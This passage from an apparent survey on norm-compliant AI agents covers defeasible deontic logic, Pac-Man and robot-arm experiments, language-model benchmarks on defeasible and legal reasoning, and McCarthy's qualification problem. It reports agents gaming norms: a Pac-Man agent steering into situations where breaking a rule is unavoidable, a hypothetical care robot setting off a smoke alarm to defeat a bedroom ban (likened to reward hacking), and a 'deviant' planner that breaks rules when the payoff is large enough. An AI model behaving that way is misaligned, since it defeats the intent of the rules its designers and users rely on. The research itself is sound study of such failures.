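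### Training an agent to comply

A supervisor that only filters actions does not change the goals the agent has learned. Neufeld compares this to a car whose program detects that a road is private only when the car reaches it. The car obeys by turning back, but choosing another route at the start would have been better.

In her 2022 follow-up, she therefore used the theorem prover during training. Whenever the agent takes an action a in a situation s, the program checks whether the rules prohibit it:

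R(s, a) = −1 if the theory for s proves O(¬a), and 0 otherwise.

The agent learns two estimates, Q_game for points and Q_norm for penalties. It can combine them by choosing the action with the highest value of Q_game + w · Q_norm, where w is a weight. Alternatively, it can keep only the actions with the highest Q_norm and choose among these by Q_game. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies comply best, because doubling it doubles the total penalty of every policy. With the first method, w still affects which actions the agent chooses.

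She tried both methods in a small maze with one ghost, training each agent for 9,000 games and testing it in 1,000. The two methods produced identical results:

| Method | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| filtering only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter stopped the violations but made the agent play much worse. Training preserved the score, but the agent still ate the ghost in about one game in seven. Most of those violations must have been avoidable, because adding the filter to the trained agent almost eliminated them and raised the number of wins.

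The differences were smaller in the full-sized maze. Filtering alone left 0.043 ghosts eaten per game, training alone 0.034, and the combination 0.021. Training probably did better than filtering because the agent learned to avoid getting caught between two scared ghosts. The second method, which puts compliance strictly first, failed completely in this maze because Pac-Man stayed at its starting point, where it could not break a rule.

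Neufeld then permitted the agent to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. Under the filter alone, the agent ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The trained agent kept avoiding both. It estimated rewards from features such as the number of ghosts nearby, and none of these features included color, so it could not learn an exception for blue ghosts. After Neufeld gave each color its own feature, the trained agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game, but it also ate 20 forbidden orange ones over 1,000 games.

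The training method also penalized two violations equally even when one was less serious, so the agent could not learn the difference. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) addresses this by counting the violations for each action. It also describes how to build a function that replaces the theorem prover, so that the prover no longer has to run at every step. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts another training technique to minimize penalties for violations, and applies it to exceptions, contrary-to-duty obligations and obligations that involve time.

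### Agents that bring about their own exceptions

A learning agent may exploit exceptions in ways nobody intended. In one of the 2022 experiments with the supervisor, Pac-Man was allowed to eat any ghost once it had broken the vegan rule. It ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 under the plain rule. The permission explains some of the increase, but the agent also broke the rule more often, 55 times in all. Neufeld and colleagues think that the extra points taught it to get into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost.

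Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls a related problem norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects rewards without doing what its designers wanted. A care robot might, for instance, be forbidden to enter the woman's bedroom at night unless the smoke alarm goes off. If it earns a reward for tidying the bedroom, it could learn to set off the alarm by burning toast. It would never break the rule, because the alarm defeats the rule before the robot goes in. This would not work if the rule had no exceptions.

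Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, presented in Luxembourg in March 2026, combines three components into a pipeline called π-NoCCHIO. The learning agent corresponds to Pinocchio, who chases rewards, and a group of advisors corresponds to Jiminy Cricket, his conscience. Each advisor represents a stakeholder, such as the user, the police or the manufacturer. The advisors supply arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, including reasons to suspend or reinstate it. The program arranges these arguments in a graph like those in Dung's theory and determines whether the agent has violated the norm. The agent learns from these results as well as from its ordinary rewards.

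The second component extracts such arguments from examples of past decisions, so designers do not have to write every exception by hand. The third is meant to discourage norm avoidance.

Alcaraz tested each component separately. He trained agents in four versions of a simulated taxi world and recorded their rewards and norm violations under two methods of putting norms ahead of rewards. He compared the extraction program with a standard statistical classifier on several datasets. For norm avoidance, he varied whether the agent or something else defeated the norm, whether the agent could reach its goal without any violation, and whether the agent had a second goal that would make it defeat the norm anyway.

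The second goal matters because a robot can cause an exception without trying to exploit it. It might burn toast and set off the alarm while making a midnight snack, without trying to get into the bedroom. If its designers penalize it whenever it sets off the alarm, it may stop making toast. To penalize only the trick, they would need some evidence of why the robot burned the toast.

### A robot arm that plans within the law

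Pac-Man's supervisor receives the exact position of every ghost, whereas a robot has to infer positions from its cameras and other sensors. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this difference matters. It applied defeasible deontic logic to a simulated robot arm that pushes a 9-centimeter cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each about 13 centimeters wide. The cube starts in an outer cell and has to reach the opposite one, so the shortest route goes through the center cell, which is normally off limits.

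A colored sign can change what the law requires. With the names simplified, the main rules are:

R2: cube ⇒_O ¬center

R4: green ⇒_P center

R5: yellow ⇒_O checkIn

R7: checkIn, yellow ⇒ green

R7b: checkIn, visitedCenter, yellow ⇒ red

R10: cube ⇒_O ¬center ⊗ exitCenter

The superiority relation contains R4 > R2, R4 > R10 and R7b > R7. At the start of a run the sign turns yellow, and the arm must push the cube into one of two check-in cells. If the cube has stayed out of the center until then, the sign turns green and the cube may enter the center. If it has already been in the center, the sign turns red.

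Under a red sign, another rule requires the cube to be in the center, while R2 still requires it to stay out. Neither rule outranks the other, and the logic treats both options as permitted. Rule R9 prohibits the robot from moving whenever this happens. The designers have thus decided in advance that the robot should stop when its rules conflict and no priority resolves the conflict.

The planner receives a camera image and the arm's position, but not the cube's. A neural network called a world model predicts how the scene would change after a push, and small programs called probes read the cube's position and the sign's color from the network's internal state. The planner explores many sequences of up to three pushes, carries out the first push of the best sequence, then plans again.

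Waldner and colleagues compared three types of agent. The "realistic" agent ignores the law and picks the plan that brings the cube closest to its goal. The "social" agent discards every push that it predicts will break the law. The "deviant" agent counts each predicted violation as 6.7 centimeters of extra distance, so it will break a rule if that brings the cube more than half a cell closer to the goal. Each agent attempted 50 variations of each of eight tasks, or 400 runs.

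The realistic agent reached the goal in 99.8% of its runs, the deviant agent in 95.8% and the social agent in 66.2%. The social agent obeyed the law in 64.7% of its runs, about 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. It reached the goal about as often as it obeyed the law because a violation turned the sign red and the robot had to stop, which usually kept it from reaching the goal.

The social agent also responded to the sign. When the center was off limits, the agent pushed the cube there 7.4% of the times it could have, compared with 53.5% when the sign was green.

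In a second experiment, the researchers turned the sign white at the third step of each run and added R11, a rule requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. In 152 of the 400 runs the cube was in the center when the rules changed, and in 112 of those it had entered legally while the sign was green. R10 includes a duty to leave the center after entering it unlawfully, and in 114 of the 152 runs the cube was back in a legal cell by the next step. It returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs. The designers did not have to retrain anything. The experiment also shows why a contrary-to-duty rule is useful even for an agent that tries to comply, since a change in the law can put it in violation.

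### False facts and several readings of one rule

The social agent discarded every push that it predicted would be illegal, yet it broke the law in about a third of its runs. Waldner and colleagues tested how much of this was due to faulty perception and prediction by giving another agent the simulator's true positions. That agent used the same rules and planner, and it obeyed the law in 93% of its runs.

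The term "grounding isomorphism gap" refers to the difference between the world and the reasoner's facts. The predicted position of the cube was wrong by 3.1 centimeters on average. The error was at least 6.7 centimeters in one push out of ten, and at least 19 centimeters, more than the width of a cell, in one out of a hundred. The planner could therefore approve a push that was predicted to leave the cube in a legal cell but actually left it in the center.

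A reasoner can also derive duties from false facts. The reasoner told the social agent to leave the center 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not there. The reasoning was valid and the rule was correct, but the robot spent time correcting violations it had not committed, and a compliance rate does not measure that lost time.

Waldner and colleagues closed much of the gap by adding a safety margin of 4 centimeters to the outline of the cube that the planner had to keep out of the center. Compliance rose from 64.7% to 88.7%, and the robot also reached its goal more often. The margin absorbs typical errors but not the rare ones that exceed a whole cell. The researchers leave the best size for the margin to future work. With too large a margin, a care robot might be unable to pass anyone in a narrow hallway.

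The second gap lies between the reasoner's conclusion and the robot's movements. Waldner and colleagues call it the ontological isomorphism gap. "Keep the cube out of the center" could refer to the midpoint of the cube or to the whole cube, and it could apply throughout each push or only when the cube is at rest. All of these readings are faithful to the rule. The researchers scored the same runs under each of them, considering only the ban on the center:

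| What has to stay out of the center | Realistic | Deviant | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole cube, throughout | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| the whole cube, at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| its midpoint, throughout | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| its midpoint, at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |

The social agent's compliance rate varies by 32.3 percentage points, although its behavior is the same in every row. It might have followed the rules less strictly if it had planned under one of the more lenient readings, but these figures don't test that. Waldner and colleagues want legislators to specify the physical reading they intend for each rule, since otherwise an engineer makes a legal decision without anyone noticing.

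Traffic law raises the same question. Waldner and colleagues report that Bhuiyan, Governatori and two co-authors had used defeasible deontic logic to apply the law to automated vehicles in simulation. Their 2024 paper is about checking vehicles' maneuvers against traffic rules. Such rules often depend on vague terms like "safe". Neufeld suggests a rule that moving within one meter of another object counts as unsafe, but even that leaves open whether to measure from the car's wheels or its mirrors, and whether a pedestrian's umbrella counts as part of the pedestrian.

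### Filtering and training compared

The supervisor has a guarantee that training lacks. Neufeld and colleagues prove that their filter returns either a set of compliant actions or an empty set, so the agent breaks a known rule only if it has no alternative. This guarantee holds only if the supervisor's facts are true, so it fails when the robot doesn't detect a defeater. For training, Neufeld proves only that if a policy without violations exists, an agent that learns an optimal policy will find one. Her trained agents fell short of that in the small maze, even after 9,000 games.

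The deviant agent's results also illustrate the risk of turning rules into penalties. The agent took the law into account in every plan, but it violated the ban on the center in more than half of its runs, because the benefit often outweighed the penalty. Designers can raise the penalty, but too high a penalty may make the robot behave like the Pac-Man that refused to move.

In the robot arm experiment, the logical reasoning took only 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each push. But it can slow training considerably if the theorem prover has to run at every step. Neufeld reports that the function she builds to replace the prover makes training dramatically faster. Filtering can make an agent much worse at its task, because its policy takes no account of the filter. Training the agent to follow the rules avoids some of that loss, but the agent has to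 learn again whenever the rules change. If the woman tells her care robot that it may no longer discuss her medication, a filter can enforce this immediately, as can GRACE, the system with a separate moral module.

The legislated planner falls between the two approaches. It filters actions, but applies the filter to predicted pushes during planning, so it can choose a legal route from the start and still obey a rule added a moment ago. How much this helps depends on how far ahead it can predict.

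Foresight matters most for violations the agent could have avoided earlier. Suppose the care robot promises the daughter it will stay in the house all afternoon, then promises the doctor it will collect a prescription at three o'clock. Neither promise breaks a rule when the robot makes it, so a filter that checks one action at a time allows both. At three o'clock the supervisor can only select the lesser evil. The arm's planner, which looks three pushes ahead, would not have predicted the conflict either.

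A trained agent could learn not to make the second promise, but only if its designers penalize it for causing the conflict. Under Neufeld's 2022 method, if collecting the prescription has priority over staying in the house, collecting it is fully compliant and the robot receives no penalty for the broken promise. She thinks this is correct for a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to the hospital, since the emergency is not the driver's fault. When the agent's own actions have caused the conflict, she suggests that it might deserve a penalty whatever it does next. Applying that idea would require a record of how the conflict arose, but her penalty depends only on the current situation and action.

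## How well language models reason with exceptions

The systems described so far need somebody to write their rules in a formal language. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might remove that need. The care robot's designers could give a model the instructions in plain English and let it decide when an exception applies, or have it translate the instructions into formal rules for a theorem prover to apply.

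### Recognizing a defeater

To test whether models notice when a new fact affects a conclusion, Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, built about 95,000 questions from 8,726 generalizations about animals. Each question states a generalization, draws a conclusion about a made-up animal, adds a fact, and asks whether the conclusion is now more likely, less likely or unaffected. For example:

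- Cats sleep in trees. Cheetahs are cats. A Wumox is a cheetah.
- Conclusion: Wumoxes sleep in trees.
- Additional information: Cheetahs do not sleep in trees.

The expected answer is "less likely". Defeasible logic goes further. With "wumox" as a fact, the theory is

wumox → cheetah

cheetah → cat

c₁: cat ⇒ trees

c₂: cheetah ⇒ ¬trees

c₂ > c₁

Every cheetah is a cat, so the cheetah rule is more specific and ranks higher. Adding c₂ changes the theory's conclusion from +∂trees to +∂¬trees, so the reasoner should withdraw the first conclusion and accept the opposite.

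Seven of the twelve models gave the expected answer to more than 95% of the questions with this pattern, and GPT-4o reached 99.4%. But no model did well on all kinds of question. Llama 3 had the best overall F1 score, 0.64, and Llama 2 had the worst, 0.32. This score penalizes a model for neglecting any of the three answers. Llama 3 almost always recognized supporting and defeating facts, but it treated nearly every irrelevant fact as relevant. For example, if told that dogs, which are not cats, do not sleep in trees, it would change its estimate for the Wumox.

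GPT-4o had the opposite problem. On a smaller set of questions, it recognized at least 94% of the irrelevant facts, but it usually answered "no impact" to supporting facts too, such as that leopards are cats and sleep in trees. Its F1 score was 0.40. Under defeasible logic, "no impact" would be the right answer to these, because the rule about cats already yields the conclusion and another example doesn't change it. The expected answers reflect how people judge the strength of evidence, so a model can score low without mishandling exceptions.

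A high score doesn't show that a model handles exceptions well, either. Allaway and McKeown found that most models answered "less likely" more often when the additional information contained the word "not". The fact about cheetahs contains "not", so a model could get that question right without using the rules.

### Withdrawing a conclusion

A care robot also has to change its answer when a defeater turns up. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested whether language models do this, using a program that generates conversations about made-up objects. Each conversation reveals facts one at a time, and after each fact the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether a conclusion holds. A second program computes the right answer. When two rules conflict, it applies the more specific one, or returns "unknown" if neither is more specific. In some conversations two experts disagree,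 and the model is told which is more reliable.

The main test used 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. GPT-5.1 averaged 72.5%, while Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, averaged 78.3%. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.2%.

Most of the nine models showed confirmation bias, which means that they accepted evidence for their earlier answer more readily than evidence against it. Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases in which a model had answered "yes" and then received new evidence:

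bias gap = accuracy after supporting evidence − accuracy after defeating evidence.

| Model | Gap with default rules | Gap with inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 0.01 | 0.07 |

With default rules, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer after only 3.5% of the defeating updates. Extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, almost eliminated the gap for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but its gap was still 0.67.

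Some models correctly identified the effect of the new evidence but failed to revise the conclusion. GPT-5-mini classified 95.4% of the defeating updates as weakening the conclusion, but answered the question about the conclusion correctly only 20.3% of the time. A care robot with this fault might report that the danger to the grandson weakens the case for secrecy and still keep the secret.

The order of the questions also affected accuracy. Gemma-4-31B classified 97.0% of the defeating updates correctly when it answered the yes-or-no question first, but 26.4% when it answered the question about the effect first.

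The scoring may exaggerate the problem. Some updates state only that an object is an exception to a rule. In defeasible logic, this undercuts the conclusion without establishing its opposite, so the answer should be "unknown", but the scoring program appears to accept only "no". If so, a model that switched to "unknown" would be wrongly marked incorrect. Sadhu and colleagues report that several models kept answering "yes", which is wrong under either standard.

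Models can also fail to leave a question open. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a question bank, includes the question of whether one can infer that Republican Quakers are pacifists if Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. The right answer is no, because neither rule outranks the other. In a small experiment with conflicting rules, *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4o did not seem to allow for a statement and its negation both being unprovable.

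Neither DEFREASING nor DERELAB tested stronger models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The result for Qwen3-32B suggests newer reasoning models might do better, but Sadhu and colleagues tested only two configurations with reasoning enabled, and the two gave very different results.

### Obligation and permission

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues tested five models on inferences about duties, using 11 patterns with one premise and 8 with two. None of the patterns involves an exception that defeats a rule. GPT-4o did best, scoring 97.0% on the one-premise questions and 92.3% on the two-premise questions when the prompt included a solved example of each pattern. Without examples, it scored 84.2% and 78.3%.

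Most of the models often rejected the inference from "obligatory" to "permitted", yet they tended to accept the logically equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The wording was partly responsible. GPT-4o denied that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health", which is reasonable given the phrase "can choose to". The models also tended to infer "You must tell the truth or lie" from "You must tell the truth". This is Ross's paradox again, and a robot that treated the conclusion as an instruction could satisfy it by lying.

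The subject matter affected the results even when the logical pattern was the same. On the one-premise questions, GPT-4o, given no examples, scored 94.0% when the statements agreed with common sense, 87.3% when they contained nonsense words, and 72.3% when they contradicted common sense. Phi-4, by contrast, did best on the statements that contradicted common sense. The effect of subject matter could matter for exceptions, because an instruction to reveal a confidence may sound wrong to someone who doesn't know about the danger. The study covers only five models, all from 2024.

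### Translating written rules

The case for automatic translation is largely about labor. According to Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, an experienced person can formalize only four or five pages of law a day. They had models translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic and compared the results with 52 rules written by experts:

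| Model | Rules it produced | Rules that matched an expert's | Share of the 52 expert rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57 | 36 | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 32 | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 31 | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o with extra training | 45 | 36 | 69.2% |

The extra training used 44 other passages of the code. All the models correctly distinguished obligations, permissions and prohibitions, but they made other mistakes that affect exceptions.

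One passage allows a company to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. One translation stated these exceptions as permissions but left out the general ban on closing complaints. A program using that translation could never prove that closing a complaint is prohibited, so the company would have weak permission to close any complaint.

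Another translation included the ban but made the absence of every exception a premise:

¬consent, ¬clauseC, ¬clauseD, ¬clauseE ⇒_O ¬close

This has the same problem as the classical rule about confidences, because the program must prove that the customer did not consent before it can apply the ban. Horner and colleagues recommend using only the existence of a complaint as the premise.

Some exceptions could never take effect. The models wrote rules that permit closing a complaint if the company has complied with clause 8.2.1(c), but they wrote no rule for determining whether it has complied. They also gave the same condition different names in different passages, so one rule's conclusion could not trigger another rule.

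Horner and colleagues left out the superiority relation, which sets priorities between conflicting rules, because it rarely occurred in their data. Their results therefore don't show whether a model would correctly rank preventing danger above keeping a confidence.

The percentages also need caution because experts disagree about what a correct translation is. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced people formalized parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Even after they agreed on a common set of terms, only 26% to 53% of their rules matched in meaning. A model's rule may therefore differ from the expert's and still be defensible. If a model produces a rule that the text supports but the experts left out, the comparison also counts it as an error.

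Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, had one AI agent translate articles of the EU's data protection law into rules with conditions and exceptions, and four others check its work. After 400 samples had passed, people selected 120 that seemed clear, reviewed them again, and still found serious errors.

In one sample, a company hires a medical provider to examine its machine operators. The law lets health professionals process medical data for this purpose, but the company's human resources department also wants the employees' anxiety scores. The agent treated the whole program as one activity, so it applied the exception for health professionals to the department too. The agent's rule was logically sound and had passed the automatic checks. A care robot could make the same mistake by concluding that the woman's son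 may read her medical record because her doctor may.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the agents did well when a right depended on a short list of explicit conditions. They did worse with narrow exceptions, rights without exceptions, and violations by omission. In one sample, the agent treated checking the customer's identity as a condition of having a right, when it is only a step in exercising it.

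*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) describes a more gradual method for traffic rules. The model first identifies who may do what and under which conditions, then writes out facts that the text leaves implicit, such as what a road marking prohibits. It then translates the result into Prolog. Writing out the implicit facts should help with missing premises, and a reviewer can check them in plain English, but the model may also add a false one.

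### Who should judge the exceptions?

The best argument for letting a model judge directly is that it can recognize considerations nobody has written down. Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) tested models against philosophers' checklists of what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should consider. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 70.9% of the philosophers' points in ordinary answers. When it wrote a checklist itself, it covered 89.0%, compared with 88.0% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' checklists also included many relevant points that the philosophers had missed.

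However, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2%. Listing plausible considerations is apparently fairly easy, and Zhu and Lazar distinguish this from organizing them into a reasonable answer. DERELAB shows how large the gap between these abilities can be, since GPT-5-mini usually recognized a defeater but still kept the defeated conclusion.

A formal reasoner does not have this fault. If it has a rule about a defeater and the defeater is among its facts, it applies the rule every time, and the designers can trace which rule decided the case. Language models are less predictable. Horner and colleagues sometimes got different translations from the same model even with settings meant to prevent this. But a formal reasoner can use only the rules and facts it has been given. If the woman reads aloud from a play, a language model might infer that she is rehearsing even though no designer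 thought of a rule about plays.

Designers can combine the two. A model could translate the instructions into rules before the robot goes into service, and people could then review them and add the priorities. Later the model could supply facts from conversations and suggest exceptions, much as engineers use models to look for defeaters in safety arguments. GRACE, with its therapy assistant, already separates a language model from the module that applies the moral rules.

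If the model suggests an exception that the rules don't cover, the designers could treat it like a defeater rule, which can block an action but not justify another. The model could then stop the robot from telling the doctor something, but could not make it tell the neighbors. This limits the harm from a bad suggestion, but blocking an action can also be harmful. A model that treats irrelevant facts as relevant, as Llama 3 did, would keep interrupting the robot, and might stop it from calling an ambulance when it should.

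## Can every possible defeater be identified?

Suppose the woman tells her care robot in confidence that she has been sending money to a man she met online. The robot's rules list three exceptions to secrecy: danger to someone's life, the woman's consent and a court order. The robot knows of none that applies, so it tells no one. The man is a swindler, and by the time her daughter finds out, the woman has lost her savings.

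The robot made no mistake in its logic. Somebody who asks whether it is reliable could be asking for any of three guarantees:

- The robot's conclusion follows from its rules and facts.
- Its rules contain every relevant defeater.
- It detects each listed defeater whenever that defeater is present.

Logic guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Here the designers had not listed fraud, so the swindle was an unlisted defeater. If they had listed it but the robot had mistaken the man's messages for ordinary love letters, the swindle would have been an undetected defeater. The woman loses her savings either way, but the designers would have to add a rule in the first case and improve the robot's perception in the second. Factual errors like the one in the second case caused most of the violations by the robot arm that pushed a cube around a grid.

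Designers use default rules so that a robot can reach a conclusion without a complete list of exceptions. But even when the rule is good and every fact is true, the conclusion is right only if no unlisted defeater is present.

### The qualification problem

John McCarthy met this difficulty when he tried to express common sense in logic. His *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of a rule for when a person can cross a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone will still be able to think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

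McCarthy illustrates this in the same paper with the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagines a solver who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. Told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out either. If you exclude bridges, he suggests a helicopter. When you lose patience and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

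McCarthy's answer was circumscription, which assumes that a predicate applies to nothing except what the facts force it to apply to. Let A(P) be a statement of the facts that contains the predicate P, and let Φ be any condition one might put in its place. Circumscribing P adds the assumption

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)).

If the facts would still hold with Φ in place of P, and everything that meets Φ also meets P, then only things that meet Φ meet P.

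Let Releases(x) mean that x releases the robot from the woman's secret. The robot knows only that she confided in it, which doesn't involve Releases. Let Φ be a condition that nothing meets. The robot's facts still hold when Φ replaces Releases, and everything that meets Φ trivially meets Releases. The robot can therefore conclude that nothing releases it from the secret. If somebody adds Releases(swindle) to the facts, this choice of Φ no longer works, and the robot can conclude at most that nothing except the swindle releases it.

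The robot has now derived "there are no other defeaters" as a formal conclusion, but only by assuming that anything it had no information about did not exist. McCarthy acknowledges that the conclusion about the boat is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. In a puzzle, the reasoner may assume by convention that nothing exists beyond what the text mentions or implies. If six people at a real river bank asked you for help crossing, you would treat "there is no bridge" as a hypothesis and perhaps go and look. McCarthy calls circumscription a rule of inference in puzzles and a "rule of conjecture" in life.

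Some people suggested to McCarthy that probabilities would avoid the difficulty, since a bridge or a sea monster is merely improbable. He replied that a person has to think of a possibility before giving it a probability, and people normally settle on the ordinary reading of the puzzle without thinking of sea monsters. One could estimate how often surprises of any kind occur without describing them, but only from experience.

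*Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) treats what an observer can conclude from the available information and how to search through possibilities as separate questions. The qualification problem concerns the available information, so it would remain even if a computer could search instantly.

### Hart's "unless"

Lawyers had run into open-ended lists of exceptions long before. In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights", which Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, considers perhaps the first clear statement of defeasibility. Hart's main example is the contract. A law student learns that a valid contract needs at least two parties, an offer and an acceptance. But a contract that meets these conditions may still fail for reasons such as fraud, duress or insanity, so the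 student also has to learn which exceptions can follow the word "unless".

Hart thought it would be misleading to replace the open clause with a single positive condition, such as that both parties must consent freely, because "free consent" in such a rule summarizes the defenses that courts recognize. The care robot's designers would have the same trouble if they replaced their list with the condition that nothing makes secrecy wrong, because the robot could not apply this rule even though it would be correct.

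Hart later disowned the paper, but Loui points out that critics found its account of defeasibility the most agreeable part. The more contentious claim was that to say somebody did something is to hold them responsible for it.

Courts can manage with an open "unless" because someone who signed a contract under duress has every reason to say so, and a judge has the authority to decide whether to admit a new kind of excuse. The woman's robot lacks that authority, and the woman, who would most want to mention the swindle, doesn't know about it.

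### Why a system cannot check its own list

A simple argument shows that the robot cannot reliably detect when its own list of defeaters is missing something.

Let d(s) be everything the system records about a situation s, expressed in its own vocabulary. Whatever procedure f the system uses, it works from d(s), so for any two situations,

if d(s₁) = d(s₂), then f(d(s₁)) = f(d(s₂)).

Let s₁ be a situation in which the man the woman met online is honest, and s₂ one in which he is a swindler. The robot has no term for fraud or for anything that would reveal it, so it records both situations identically. It should keep quiet in s₁ and tell the daughter in s₂, but it will do the same thing in both.

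The designers could add a program that checks whether the list of defeaters is adequate for a given case. This program would also work from d(s), so it would give the same answer for the honest man as for the swindler. The list is adequate in s₁ and inadequate in s₂, so that answer would be wrong in one of them. Choosing at random wouldn't help, because the robot would still report fraud equally often in both cases.

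Adding an item called "something else" to the list does not help either. McCarthy wanted reasoners to be able to talk about an unspecified "something wrong with the boat", and he challenged critics to express "besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without such entities. Designers can add a term like this, and a person could use it to tell the robot that an unlisted exception applies. Until somebody does, the robot has no evidence about such an exception in either situation.

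The argument applied to some early expert systems. McCarthy (2006), in *Draft Information in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s. It had terms for diseases, symptoms and drugs, but none for events in time, and none for patients, since it assumed there was only one. A doctor therefore could not tell MYCIN that the last patient with the same symptoms had died, which might be a strong reason to reconsider the treatment. McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, calls such programs "brittle" because they are difficult to extend beyond what their designers originally had in mind.

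People have the same limitation at any given moment. McCarthy's example is the physicist Lord Kelvin, who estimated the age of the earth in the 19th century by assuming that it had begun as molten rock and calculating how long it would take to cool. His first result was 98 million years, which he later reduced to between 20 and 40 million. According to McCarthy, Kelvin calculated correctly but assumed that the earth had no sources of heat beyond those he could infer from the science of his day. One such source, radioactive decay, was unknown until Henri Becquerel discovered it in 1896. Kelvin may also have missed something else, since the engineer John Perry had objected in 1895 that heat might travel through the earth's interior much more easily than Kelvin supposed, which would allow a far greater age.

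Kelvin could not have found his error by rechecking the calculation. Evidence against his result came from geologists, who had counted layers of sediment and concluded that the earth was much older. Similarly, the woman's bank could call the robot's designers and tell them something that no test of the rules would reveal.

The argument shows only that the system cannot certify its list as complete. The list may still be complete, because the designers may have thought of everything. A richer vocabulary reduces the number of cases that look the same to the system. A language model that reads the man's messages can draw many distinctions that a program with three listed exceptions cannot. It still cannot distinguish cases that differ only in something its input leaves out, such as what the man does with the money.

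### Where a complete list is possible

In some domains, a person has decided in advance which facts can matter. Nothing outside the rules of chess can make a move illegal, so a program can contain every exception to the rule that a pawn moves one square forward. McCarthy calls such a setting a bounded informatic situation. One of his examples is the "blocks world", a simplified table of toy blocks. The program's language can express that one block is on another, but not that it is partly on another. This works as long as the program never makes the robot leave a block in an ambiguous position, so the designers closed the domain partly by limiting what the robot does.

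In a closed domain with a finite number of features, designers can check every case. With 20 yes-or-no features there are

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

situations, and each added feature doubles the number. At the average speed of the theorem prover in the Pac-Man experiments, checking 20 features would take about 19 minutes, and checking 40 would take about 38 years.

The designers also need to know the right answer in each situation. If a panel of people spent one minute on each of the 1,048,576 cases, eight hours a day, they would need almost six years. For this reason, designers normally write a specification, a general statement of what the rules must achieve, and have a program look for a situation that violates it. For example, they may want the robot's rules about secrets to give a verdict in every case. They can add three lines to the earlier answer set program and let the solver choose the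 facts:

```
confided.
{consent; danger}.
secret    :- confided, not exception, not -secret.
exception :- consent.
-secret   :- danger.
:- secret.
:- -secret.
```

The second line allows the solver to include either fact, both or neither. The last two lines discard every answer set in which the rules produce a verdict. One answer set remains, containing "consent" but not "danger", so the rules produce no verdict when the woman has consented and nobody is in danger. If no answer set had remained, this would have proved that the rules always produce one. A solver can often find such a gap, or show that there is none, without checking the cases one by one, although in the worst case the work still grows exponentially.

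A complete list of defeaters is possible in a closed domain, but the people writing it can still miss cases. Pac-Man's world is closed, yet its designers overlooked the case in which Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment.

The proof also covers only what the specification describes. Suppose a robot's sole task is to hand out tablets, and its designers have verified its rules for every combination of 20 features, such as the time of day, the dose and the patient's allergies. Then the manufacturer recalls a contaminated batch. None of the features records the batch number, so the robot hands out the recalled tablets and still complies with its specification. The designers proved that their rules were complete for the domain they described, but they also assumed that their description included everything that matters about pharmacies and patients, and no solver had checked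 that assumption.

Some machine ethics researchers still think a machine is most likely to behave well if it is restricted to a small, fully described environment. They may be right, since a recall is easier to foresee than everything an old woman might confide. But a robot that works in someone's home and listens to her conversations is in an environment that is far from small or fully described.

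### Particularism and the replies to it

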